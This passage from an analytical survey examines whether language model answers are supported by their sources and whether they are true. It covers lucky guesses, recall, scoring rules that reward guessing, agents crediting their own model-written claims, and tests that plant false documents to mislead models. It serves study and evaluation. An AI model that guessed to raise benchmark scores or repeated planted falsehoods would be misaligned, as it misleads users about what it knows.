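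The most useful rule is probably to count a claim as justified if at least one document supports it and none contradicts it, unless the documents themselves settle the conflict. Under this rule, the two notes justify neither "1932" nor "1930". They do justify "One note has 1930 and the other has 1932", which is also the answer a careful reader would give.

### Support as containment

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, gives a formal version of the support check. Start with the evidence E, add everything that permitted reasoning yields from it, and repeat until nothing new appears. Call the result E\*. If K is again the set of claims in the answer, the answer is grounded when

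K ⊆ E\*,

that is, when every claim in the answer is among those that the evidence yields.

Karpowicz proves that a program can decide this if K is finite and if the program can decide whether any given claim belongs to E\*. The program then checks the claims one at a time. The second condition holds for a train timetable when the permitted reasoning is to look up departures and compare times. It can fail for richer reasoning, since no program can decide in general what follows from a set of premises in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". For ordinary prose, the theorem assumes that the program can already decide whether a given claim follows from the text, a judgment that annotators find hard.

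Karpowicz also proves that grounding and truth are independent, as the two answers to the misprinted note illustrate. Suppose the note and the answer both give 1932. A program that reads only those two texts must give the same verdict whether the bridge opened in 1932 or 1930, so its verdict on truth would be wrong in one of those cases. To check truth, it therefore needs some further link to the facts, such as an archive or a measurement.

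Karpowicz argues that signals inside the model can't fill this gap in the worst case. The paper treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction and proves that, when they compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can have four desirable properties at once: truthful reporting, no manufactured confidence, a contribution from every relevant part, and the best available answer. This result doesn't imply that the output is false. In a worked example, a tiny model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", even though a related measure of excess confidence is positive.

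The definition of E\* assumes that extra premises never cancel an earlier conclusion, which is a problem when documents conflict. Karpowicz acknowledges that some reasoning doesn't work this way. The passengers and the two notes are both exceptions. If E contains both notes, E\* contains both years, so one supporting passage is again enough to justify an answer.

### What counts as the evidence

Karpowicz lets someone outside the model choose E, and that choice can change an answer's category. Suppose a user mentions early in a conversation that a guidebook gives 1930 as the year a bridge opened. Later the user asks when it opened, and a search program supplies two pages. Page A gives the bridge's length but no year, and page B gives the year as 1932. The model answers "1932" and cites page A.

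| Evidence | What it contains | Category of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cited source only | no year | unjustified-true |
| All supplied documents | 1932 | justified-true |
| The whole conversation | 1932 and 1930 | unjustified-true, if a contradiction cancels support |
| The training data | presumably 1932 many times, and some errors | justified-true, if one supporting text is enough |

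The answer is true in every row, but its category changes from one row to the next. Considering more evidence doesn't always make the answer better justified, because the user's message removes the support that page B provides.

The evidence an evaluator should use depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Readers who follow a citation care whether that page supports the claim, so an evaluator of citations should use only the cited source. For measuring how well a model reads, it is better to use all the supplied documents. Evaluators of personal assistants need the whole conversation, because a user's message may be the only evidence that the user is allergic to nuts. The training data are the least practical choice, because hardly any evaluator can search them and they are so large that they probably contain text that supports any popular misconception and text that contradicts it.

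Rashkin and colleagues use the conversation in a more limited way. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and the model replies "He was 25 years old", annotators need the conversation to work out who "he" is. They then check the completed claim against the source document alone. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to a separate measurement, so a claim from an unreliable page can still pass.

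A model's instructions should match the evaluator's standard for justification. *RAG-Stress* (2026), a test of how far models rely on documents, uses two alternative instructions. The strict one is to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they appear mistaken. The soft one is to prefer the model's own knowledge where the documents conflict with well-known facts. Given the misprinted note, a model under the soft instruction should answer "1932", which is unjustified-true, so it would lose points on a support score for following its instructions.

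### Explanations that persuade

Models often explain their answers. The explanation is part of the answer because the model wrote it too, so its claims need support like any others, even though people sometimes call it the justification. If an explanation could serve as evidence, a model could justify any answer by writing a paragraph in its favour.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether such explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater judged an answer without its explanation, and a rater also judged it with the explanation. The results fall into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the verdict without the explanation was right. Within each group, v is the share of correct verdicts with the explanation, and the overall score is the plain average:

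v_bal = ¼ (v_wrong, accepted + v_wrong, rejected + v_right, accepted + v_right, rejected).

Each label records whether the answer is correct and the verdict reached without the explanation. A rater who accepts every answer after reading the explanations gets 0, 0, 1 and 1 on the four labels, which averages to 0.5 regardless of how accurate the model is.

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five benchmarks, using 200 questions from each. The more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Following one model through its training gives a clearer comparison. When the small model Tulu 3.1 8B had been trained on example answers, raters who had first accepted a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem caught the error in 71.7% of cases after reading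 the explanation. After the model was trained further on which of two responses people prefer, the figure fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this further training made wrong explanations more convincing.

These raters were language models. In a smaller study, 19 students judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each student judged eight answers with explanations and eight without, so the difference is about four verdicts out of 152. That is too few to show that explanations do harm, but the students didn't gain much from them.

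Rewriting explanations in a clearer style had mixed effects. A fact-check worked better on general-knowledge questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim in an explanation, and another model rewrote the explanation with the doubtful claims flagged. Scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086 for all three small models on both benchmarks.

### Agents that supply their own text

Evidence is hardest to separate from the answer when the model is an agent, meaning that it works through a task in many steps and calls tools such as search engines, databases or other models. After each step, the software adds the result to the agent's context, the text the model reads before the next step, so much of that context may be the agent's own writing.

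Suppose an agent recalls that a bridge opened in 1932, writes the year in its notes, and later gives it as the answer. If the whole context counts as evidence, the notes support the answer. An agent could then justify any claim by writing it down first, which would make the justification check worthless. The agent's own notes therefore must not count as evidence.

It is less clear when a tool result justifies an answer. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that agent software often gives a claim more credit merely because it came through a tool. They say a claim has "warrant" if a chain of accepted inference rules connects it to observations. They sort tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations. Generators, which include language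 models, produce new claims, which can't count as observations.

In the paper's main example, an agent asks a tool called "risk expert" about a task and gets back "High risk". The tool is just another language model, but the software records its reply as an observation, and the agent bases its recommendation on it. If every tool result counts as supplied information, the agent's claim that the task is risky is justified, even though no one has examined any evidence about the task.

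Circular justification is provably unavoidable if an agent's software treats the agent's statements and tool results as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets model-written statements affect how much credit other statements get. The proof follows an example in which one model proposes a claim, a second model comments on it through a tool, the software files the comment as an observation, and the comment raises the status of the original claim. A better second model doesn't help, because it still adds no actual observation. The proposed remedy is to label each tool by class and always treat a generator's output as weak evidence.

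Checking an answer with evidence of the same type isn't necessarily circular. A second doctor's opinion is the same type of thing as the first, but asking for it isn't circular. Its value depends on whether it is reliable and whether it shares the first opinion's errors. Two copies of one model probably share many errors, so the complaint is fair for them. The fact-check by Zhu and colleagues is a counterexample to the general rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a generator and, in this sense, contributed no observations, but its comments moved the raters' verdicts closer to the truth. Software that always treated such comments as weak would underrate useful evidence.

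Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that they care about audits. An investigator who learns only that an expert tool recommended the system's action can't trace the decision back to any observation, however reliable the tool is. That is a sound point about support, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about truth. In the four-way scheme, it makes sense to exclude a second model's opinion from the evidence for "justified" but still use it to estimate whether the answer is true.

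An evaluator has to find out where a text came from, as well as which tool delivered it. A search engine would presumably count as an observer, but a language model may have written the page it returns.

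## True answers without support, from lucky guesses to remembered facts

Suppose three models receive the same note, "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in the year Franklin Roosevelt first won the presidency", and all three answer "1932" when a user asks for the year. The first model has stored nothing about the bridge or the election and picks a year from the 1930s at random. The second repeats the opening date from its training without using the note. The third works out the answer by combining the note with the election date from its training. A strict checker labels all three answers unjustified-true, because the note doesn't give the election date and the checker doesn't let readers supply it themselves.

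One answer is a lucky guess, one is recall, and one is a sound inference from background knowledge. They deserve different amounts of trust. With ten more notes of this kind, the guessing model would get about one right, while the other two models might get nearly all of them.

More careful labelling can't separate these answers. The two checks use only the claims in the answer, the supplied information and the facts, which are the same for all three models, so any rule based on these alone must give all three answers the same label. Whether an answer is lucky depends on the model's basis for preferring it to the alternatives, so an evaluator has to test the model in other circumstances, such as a second attempt or a different note. If the evaluator changes the note to read "first won re-election", the model that infers should answer "1936", while the model that recalls still answers "1932".

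### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each, and the documents it is given settle none of them. It knows 60 of the answers and guesses blindly on the other 40. About 10 of the guesses will be right, so the model scores about 70%. All of its correct answers are unjustified-true, and about one in seven is a lucky guess.

In general, if a model knows a share k of the answers and each question has m options, its expected score is

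s = k + (1 − k)/m.

Solving for k gives k = (ms − 1)/(m − 1), which recovers the 60% from the 70%. The table shows how the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses varies.

| Answers known | Options per question | Expected score | Luck among correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | 4 | 70% | 14% |
| 60% | 10 | 64% | 6% |
| 90% | 4 | 92.5% | 3% |

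The formula estimates how many answers the model knew, but not which ones, and the estimate is right only on average. The number of lucky answers among 40 blind guesses has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so 7 or 13 would not be unusual. The formula also assumes that a model either knows an answer or knows nothing about it. If the model could rule out two of the four options on each of the 40 questions, it would score about 80%, and the formula would estimate that it knew 73% of the answers.

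Lucky guesses are much rarer on open questions. Forty blind guesses at people's birthdays would produce about 0.1 correct answers on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains why models have so much to guess at. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training.

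### Tests that separate guessing from recall

The simplest test is to remove the documents and ask again. If the answer is still right, the model didn't need the documents, but it may have guessed both times. If the model fails without them, it may still have the fact stored. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of the questions without documents and 18.6% with them. By this test, Gemini would seem to recall nothing. Documents can also help a model recall a fact they don't contain, for example by naming the person a vague question is about.

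Sampling, or asking the same question several times, shows whether a model's answer is stable. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collected six answers to each question from three small models, without giving them documents to consult. One answer always used the most probable token, and the other five used some randomness in choosing tokens. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the models got all six answers right for 65–67% of the questions and none right for 29–32%. On the harder Natural Questions, the figures were 31–35% and 60–64%. The models got some but not all answers right for only 3–5% of the questions.

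Sampling can miss lucky guesses because a model may repeat the same guess. If each guess on a four-option question were independent, six correct answers in a row would happen once in 4,096 tries. But a model with no knowledge of the subject may still consistently choose one option, and then a quarter of its guesses would be correct all six times. In the example with 100 questions, sampling would expose nearly all of the 10 lucky answers if the guesses were independent, but none if the model repeated them.

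A lucky guess is less likely to recur when the prompt is reworded. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times and changed the text around them. Some versions asked for strict accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user, and some contained typos. Between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers became wrong. Mistral 7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but moved it to the Pacific when the prompt asked for replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision".

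Simhi and colleagues tested whether those answers had been guesses by steering the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations to push them towards the pattern typical of correct answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only where the model has the fact stored. On TriviaQA it corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions that the model had earlier answered correctly, but only 5–7% of the errors on questions it had never answered correctly. So at least some of the reworded prompts had stopped the model from retrieving a fact it had stored. Steering left most of the errors uncorrected, and for those it remains unclear whether the model had the fact stored.

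An evaluator can also measure the model's confidence. Simhi and colleagues measured it using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and that of the second most likely token, and how much the meaning varied across samples. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect answers. Still, 9–43% of the errors on questions the model could answer were above the cut-off, and many correct answers were below it. Confidence is an even poorer guide after a model is trained to follow instructions. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

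### Knowledge and certainty

HACK sorts false answers into four kinds along two separate axes, knowledge and certainty. Simhi and colleagues name only these four, but the same axes can also sort true answers, as in the last column of the table.

| Does the model know the answer? | Certainty | HACK's name for a false answer | A true answer in the same position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | high | certainty misalignment | reliable recall |
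| yes | low | hesitation | hesitant recall |
| no | high | uninformed guess | a lucky answer that looks like knowledge |
| no | low | informed hedging | an ordinary lucky guess |

In the two middle rows, filtering by confidence score would accept the lucky answer given with high certainty and reject the one recalled hesitantly, although only the recalled answer came from knowledge.

The last column needs some care because HACK counts a question as unknown if all six samples are wrong, so a true answer to an unknown question can appear only under some other prompt. Many lucky answers would turn up among the questions with one to five correct samples, which Simhi and colleagues set aside because there were so few. That group would probably be larger on a multiple-choice test.

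The most practical approach combines the tests by asking each question without documents, several times and in several wordings, and counting an answer as recall only if it is nearly always right. This will misclassify some individual answers, but it gives a reasonable estimate of what share of a model's true but unjustified answers are lucky guesses.

### How often unsupported additions were true

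The oldest measurements come from summarization, where anything the source article doesn't support is an addition. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators check one-sentence summaries that four systems wrote of 500 BBC articles. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained something unsupported. Over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. The best system, which was first trained on a large amount of general text, produced unsupported but true summaries for 7.8% of the articles and supported ones for 26.9%.

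A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) got quite different results in *Hallucinated but Factual!*. They labelled the 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries that a newer model, BART, had written of BBC articles from the same collection.

| Label | Items | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The article supports it | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but factual | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and not factual | 421 | 14.8% |
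| Misuses something in the article | 55 | 1.9% |

About half of the additions from outside the article were therefore true. That share may be higher, because Cao and colleagues counted an addition as not factual if they found no evidence for or against it.

Better models explain only part of the difference. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so a single error outweighed any number of true additions. In one of their examples, a system correctly added that a London mayoral election took place in 2016 but called the candidate Zac Goldwin instead of Zac Goldsmith, which made the summary false. Cao and colleagues would presumably have counted the year as a true addition and the name as a false one. Maynez and colleagues also counted a summary as factual only if all three annotators agreed, so every disputed case counted as an error. Cao and colleagues' approach was more lenient, since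 a name can be correct in a false sentence.

Cao and colleagues also found a way to predict which additions are true. They compared a name's probability under a model given only the rest of the summary with its probability under a model also given the article. A classifier that used these two probabilities, together with whether the name appears in the article, judged factuality correctly 91% of the time, compared with 81% for checking only whether the name appears in the article. The probability without the article is a graded version of asking without documents, and a high value is a sign of recall.

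None of this shows where the model learned the information it added. Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, tried to find out using models whose training data, or something close to them, are public. Stolfo compared each sentence of an answer first with the supplied documents and then with the five most similar passages in the training data. One model wrote that Barcelona's Sagrada Família would be complete in 2026. The supplied documents didn't give the year, but a training passage did, which is good evidence of recall.

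Stolfo found no source in either place for many sentences. Even for Falcon 180B, the largest model in the study, about 25% of the output in answers that contained a correct item from the key had no identified source. That figure is not a rate of lucky guessing, because an answer can contain a correct item and still be false. A small model, for example, named the right bodies of water near Cabo San Lucas but claimed that the Gulf of California connects the Pacific to the Atlantic. A search for five passages can also miss the source, especially if the model combined facts from several texts. For Falcon, Stolfo had to search a similar collection instead of the actual training data.

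### Correct answers from insufficient documents

Joren and colleagues call the documents given to a model sufficient context if they contain enough information for some plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. Judging sufficiency requires neither the model's answer nor an answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

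A correct answer from insufficient documents is unjustified-true, apart from labelling errors, because documents that support an answer are sufficient. The leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the documents were insufficient, despite instructions to rely solely on the search results.

Joren and colleagues list eight explanations. The last column of the table sorts them by the distinctions this section has drawn.

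| Why the answer may be correct | Example | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is a yes-or-no question | whether the United States has a total eclipse this year | luck |
| There are few options | which of two bands has more members | luck |
| The question is ambiguous | who is married to "a cast member" of a film with many | luck in picking the intended person |
| The documents lack one fact | which role an actress played in another series | recall |
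| The model knew the answer anyway | a question it also answers without documents | recall |
| The documents leave a link unstated | that a game called *Mickey's Safari* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series | inference |
| The answer takes many steps | how many cyclists won three races in the same year | inference, and the documents may support it after all |
| Somebody mislabelled the case | the documents were sufficient or the answer was wrong | possibly none of these |

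They believe that knowledge from training explains most of these correct answers. But many remained after they removed the questions that a model could also answer without documents, so they conclude that recall is not the only explanation. That filter keeps questions that the model declines to answer without documents, though, so some of the remaining answers may also have come from recall. They don't report how many answers each explanation covers, so we can't tell how many were lucky guesses.

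The models also declined less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with them. Much of that drop is desirable, since many of the documents contained the answer. But when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

A system that declined whenever the documents were insufficient would lose all the correct answers that come from recall and inference. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by up to about 10%, depending on the model and on how often it answered.

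### Why scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that developers who optimize models for such tests are training them to guess. Supplying documents doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still has a higher expected score than a refusal whenever the search finds nothing useful.

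Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with 0 points for a refusal. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being correct. Its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. A model therefore scores best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the announced threshold.

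The next table applies the rule to the model that has learned 60 of 100 answers and has a 25% chance of getting each of the others right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it declines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

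The derivation proves which answering rule maximizes the expected score, but it doesn't show that models will follow that rule. A model can follow the rule only if it can estimate its own chance of being right, and the confident errors in HACK show that this ability is limited. The penalty also doesn't distinguish the remaining lucky answers from other correct ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a model that is 60% sure should answer, and some of its correct answers will still be lucky.

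### How often leading models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis reported that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

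The models have improved a great deal since then. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct answers and a net score of 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined).

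This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2 it is 12/21, or about 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, have the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A low rate therefore doesn't require much knowledge, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

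A model can lower its rate without losing correct answers by declining questions it would have answered wrongly. If Claude Fable 5.2 declined half of the questions it now gets wrong, its accuracy would stay at 79% and its rate would fall from about 57% to about 29%.

These rates count only wrong guesses. A correct guess raises the accuracy score, where it can't be distinguished from recall. Because the questions are open-ended, purely lucky answers should be rare, but half-remembered answers that happen to be right may be fairly common. Some of the wrong answers may also be false memories that the model had good reason to rely on, and it would be misleading to call them guesses.

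The way the hallucination rate enters an overall score also matters. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the company's main index, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model with the results of Claude Fable 5.2 would score slightly lower overall if it replaced one refusal with a correct answer. On 3,000 questions, the accuracy part of the index would rise by 0.0033 points. But wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so the other part would fall by 0.0045 points. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

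### Whether to welcome true additions

Maynez and colleagues consider additions "acceptable if they lead to better summaries" and those summaries are factual. A good sports report, for example, draws on an understanding of the game that isn't in the match statistics. They also found that 77% of the summaries BBC journalists wrote for their own articles contained something the article didn't support, so a checker who rejects every addition would reject most of these summaries.

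Cao and colleagues agree, and cite an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker". The model's summary expanded this to European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which helps a reader who doesn't know the name. They then trained a summarizer in a way that penalized additions their classifier labeled false, but not those it labeled true. Its summaries became more factual without copying more of the article.

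The case against is that a reader who has only the document can't tell a true addition from a false one. Suppose that a true addition is worth one point to the reader and a false one costs c points. If a share q of the additions is true, they help on average only when

c < q/(1 − q).

In the BART summaries q was about 51%, so additions were worth having only if a false one did about as little harm as a true one did good. Later models do better. Among the claims that Fadeeva and colleagues collected from Llama 3B Instruct, at least 86% of the unjustified ones must have been true, given the two separate scores. Additions would then be worth having even if a false one did six times as much harm as a true one did good. That is probably good enough for background in a news summary, but not for the dose of a drug, where one false addition can do far more harm than six true ones do good. A lawyer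 who has to cite a source for every statement gains little from a true addition that has none.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the model marks its additions. If it writes "The note doesn't give the year, but I recall that the bridge opened in 1932," the reader knows to check the year somewhere other than the note. Citing the note for a year it doesn't contain is worse than giving no source, because it sends the reader to the wrong place. Marking doesn't make a guess more reliable, though, and a model that can't distinguish its guesses from its memories will mark both as recall. An evaluator should therefore measure the accuracy of marked additions separately, and a product that handles doses or legal deadlines should omit marked additions unless a second source confirms them.

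## False answers, with and without support

A product that removes every unsupported claim will still give false answers when its documents are wrong. An early measurement of this comes from GopherCite, which DeepMind built to search Google, answer from the pages it found and back each answer with a word-for-word quotation. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) reported that raters found 80% of its answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported by the quotation. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were truthful.

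Both scores cover the same answers, so at least 59.3 − 22.4 = 36.9% of the answers were rated as supported but were not truthful. This happened even though raters were instructed to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both quotations as support, but the first supports only a claim about a slogan, and the second only a claim about a fictional fireman. On a strict reading, both answers are unjustified-false, so the 36.9% probably includes some answers that don't belong in the justified-false category.

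Having to quote a source made GopherCite more likely to make such errors. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so there is little to quote in support of the true answer. Where people have written articles debunking a misconception, such as the myth that we use only 10% of our brains, GopherCite could quote one and answer correctly.

### When the source is wrong

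A misprint or an undated old policy gives the reader no sign that anything is wrong, so an answer that repeats it is justified-false. Satire, advertising and fiction usually carry signs that they are not reliable sources of fact, so the category of a false answer based on them depends on whether those signs reached the model.

In December 2024, Google's AI overview, the summary at the top of its search results, described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* using details from a wiki where fans invent films. The software developer Simon Willison got the same result and found that the wiki openly describes its contents as fan-created. If the model received that description, the answer was unjustified-false, because a careful reader wouldn't have concluded that the film existed. If the model received only the plot and the invented release date, the answer was justified-false. Users can't tell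 which, because they don't see the text the search program passed to the model.

Willison called the error a hallucination, and some readers objected that the model had only summarized what it was given. Mike Caulfield, who developed a method for checking online sources, argues similarly in a passage Willison quoted in 2025. Caulfield wants to reserve the word for claims that come from no source. In his example, Google's AI mode sometimes gave wrong answers about a photograph, but those answers "correctly summarized online content that contained misinformation".

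The distinction is useful in practice because a model that summarizes misinformation needs better evidence, and telling it to stop inventing things won't help. Caulfield suggests asking for the evidence for and against the claim, which gets the model to look further. Willison accepted the objection about the model but still held Google's system responsible for making false statements about the world. That also seems right. Someone evaluating only how the model read its sources can pass the *Encanto* answer if the model wasn't given the disclaimer, but someone evaluating the whole product has to fail it.

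### Contradicting the text, inventing, and borrowing

An unjustified-false answer can contradict the supplied information, or it can include an invented detail. A user asked GopherCite on what day the pubs ran dry in "9-3", a poem about a Welsh rugby team's victory over New Zealand. GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977". The lines it quoted contain no date, and 17 March 1977 was a Thursday.

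Some answers that seem invented are taken from a text about something else. Suppose the question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and the supplied text gives the figure for 1 January 2016. The text is true but does not establish the 2015 wage, so a model that answers with the 2016 figure gives an unjustified-false answer.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared this error with copying a false text. Its 959 multiple-choice questions each included an option for insufficient information. One misleading text stated a true fact about the wrong year, place or entity. The other falsely stated the same fact about the year, place or entity in the question, so both texts pointed to the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues counted how often a model switched to that answer on questions it could answer without any text.

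| Misleading text | Category of the wrong answer | Switched with this text alone | Switched with a correct text added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, but about another year, place or entity | unjustified-false | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False, about the right one | justified-false | 75.4% | 21.0% |

(The category is for the misleading text alone. Once a correct text contradicts the false one, the wrong answer is no longer justified if a contradiction cancels support.)

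A correct text almost eliminated the borrowing but not the copying. The models switched in 38.1% of cases when the false text came before the correct one and in 3.9% when it came after. When asked directly, they recognized only 62.4% of the texts about another year, place or entity as inapplicable. The six models had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

### Which part to repair

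Suppose a shop refunds purchases within 30 days, but its assistant tells an ordinary customer "60 days". The error probably came from the source, the search program or the model.

| What went wrong | Category | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy page has a misprint, 60 instead of 30 | justified-false | correct the page |
| The search returned last year's policy, which has 60 and no date | justified-false | remove or date the old page |
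| The search returned the policy for business customers, which has 60 | unjustified-false | improve the search, and train the model to check whom a policy covers |
| The search returned the delivery policy, which has no refund period | unjustified-false | improve the search, and train the model to decline |
| The search returned the right policy and the model misread it | unjustified-false | change the model or its instructions |

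When an answer is justified-false, the model read the retrieved text correctly, though it may have ignored a correct answer stored in its parameters. The error may come from a bad source or from a search that picked the wrong version of a source, and the category doesn't distinguish the two. The model is always partly responsible for an unjustified-false answer because it could have declined to answer, but the search may also have returned nothing useful.

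To find the cause of a false answer, an evaluator can check whether the collection contains a correct document. If it doesn't, someone has to write one or fix an existing one. If it does but the search missed it, the evaluator can give the document to the model by hand and ask again. The search was probably at fault if the model now answers correctly; otherwise the problem is probably in the model.

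### Planting false documents

Researchers can avoid much of this investigation by planting the error themselves. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* did so with Fakepedia, a collection of paragraphs that a language model wrote around false claims, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Each question offered a choice between the paragraph's answer, which was justified-false, and the correct answer, which was unjustified-true. The table shows how often some models from 2023 chose the paragraph's answer.

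| Model | With an instruction to rely only on the text | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 90% |
| Llama 2 70B | 90% | 73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 1% |

Model size doesn't explain the differences, since two models with 7 billion parameters are at opposite ends of the range. GPT-4 Turbo usually gave the true answer even when instructed to use only the text.

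*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) used longer texts. A language model wrote several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong answer to each of about 1,000 school science questions. For a question about why a tree branch floats, it wrote evidence that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a text. When given the false text and told to use only that text, it gave the text's wrong answer 47.5% of the time.

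FaithEval counts the planted answer as correct, so a perfect score on this part of the test means every answer is justified-false. That is reasonable for a test of whether models follow the instruction, and people who took a sample of the questions found the planted answer 95% of the time. But other tests count the same behaviour as an error, so the scores can't be compared without checking which answer each test counts as correct.

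Claims like magnetic wood are also unusually easy for models to resist. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave some of FaithEval's questions to five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also wrote false articles based on advanced psychology, economics and health questions that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. The models followed the false text least often on FaithEval, but usually followed the new articles. One article recommends draining the space around a stabbing victim's lungs, although the symptoms call for draining fluid from around the heart.

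A smaller falsehood has less effect. *RAG-Stress* changed a single assertion in each document and counted how often a model abandoned an answer it had gotten right without documents. On trivia questions, seven systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, switched to the planted answer about 22% of the time when instructed to give the documents priority, and about 10% of the time when allowed to override the documents with their own knowledge.

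How often a model adopts a false answer from a passage depends heavily on whether its training data covered the subject. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) planted false answers in passages about events from before and after the end of the models' training data. The instructions allowed a model to override the passage if it believed another answer. GPT-5.1 still adopted 42.7% of the false answers about the earlier events and 92.0% of those about the later ones. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may adopt fewer false answers, though even they can't recall events that took place after their training.

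### Follow, correct or report

When a document seems wrong, a model can follow it, correct it, or report the conflict to the user.

**Follow.** The case for following the document is that people supply documents precisely because the model's knowledge may be missing or out of date. An apparent error may just be news. Suppose the document has probability d of being right about a question and the model's stored answer has probability m. If their errors are independent, the document alone is right with probability d(1 − m), and the model alone is right with probability m(1 − d). Following the document is the better bet when

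d(1 − m) > m(1 − d), which simplifies to d > m.

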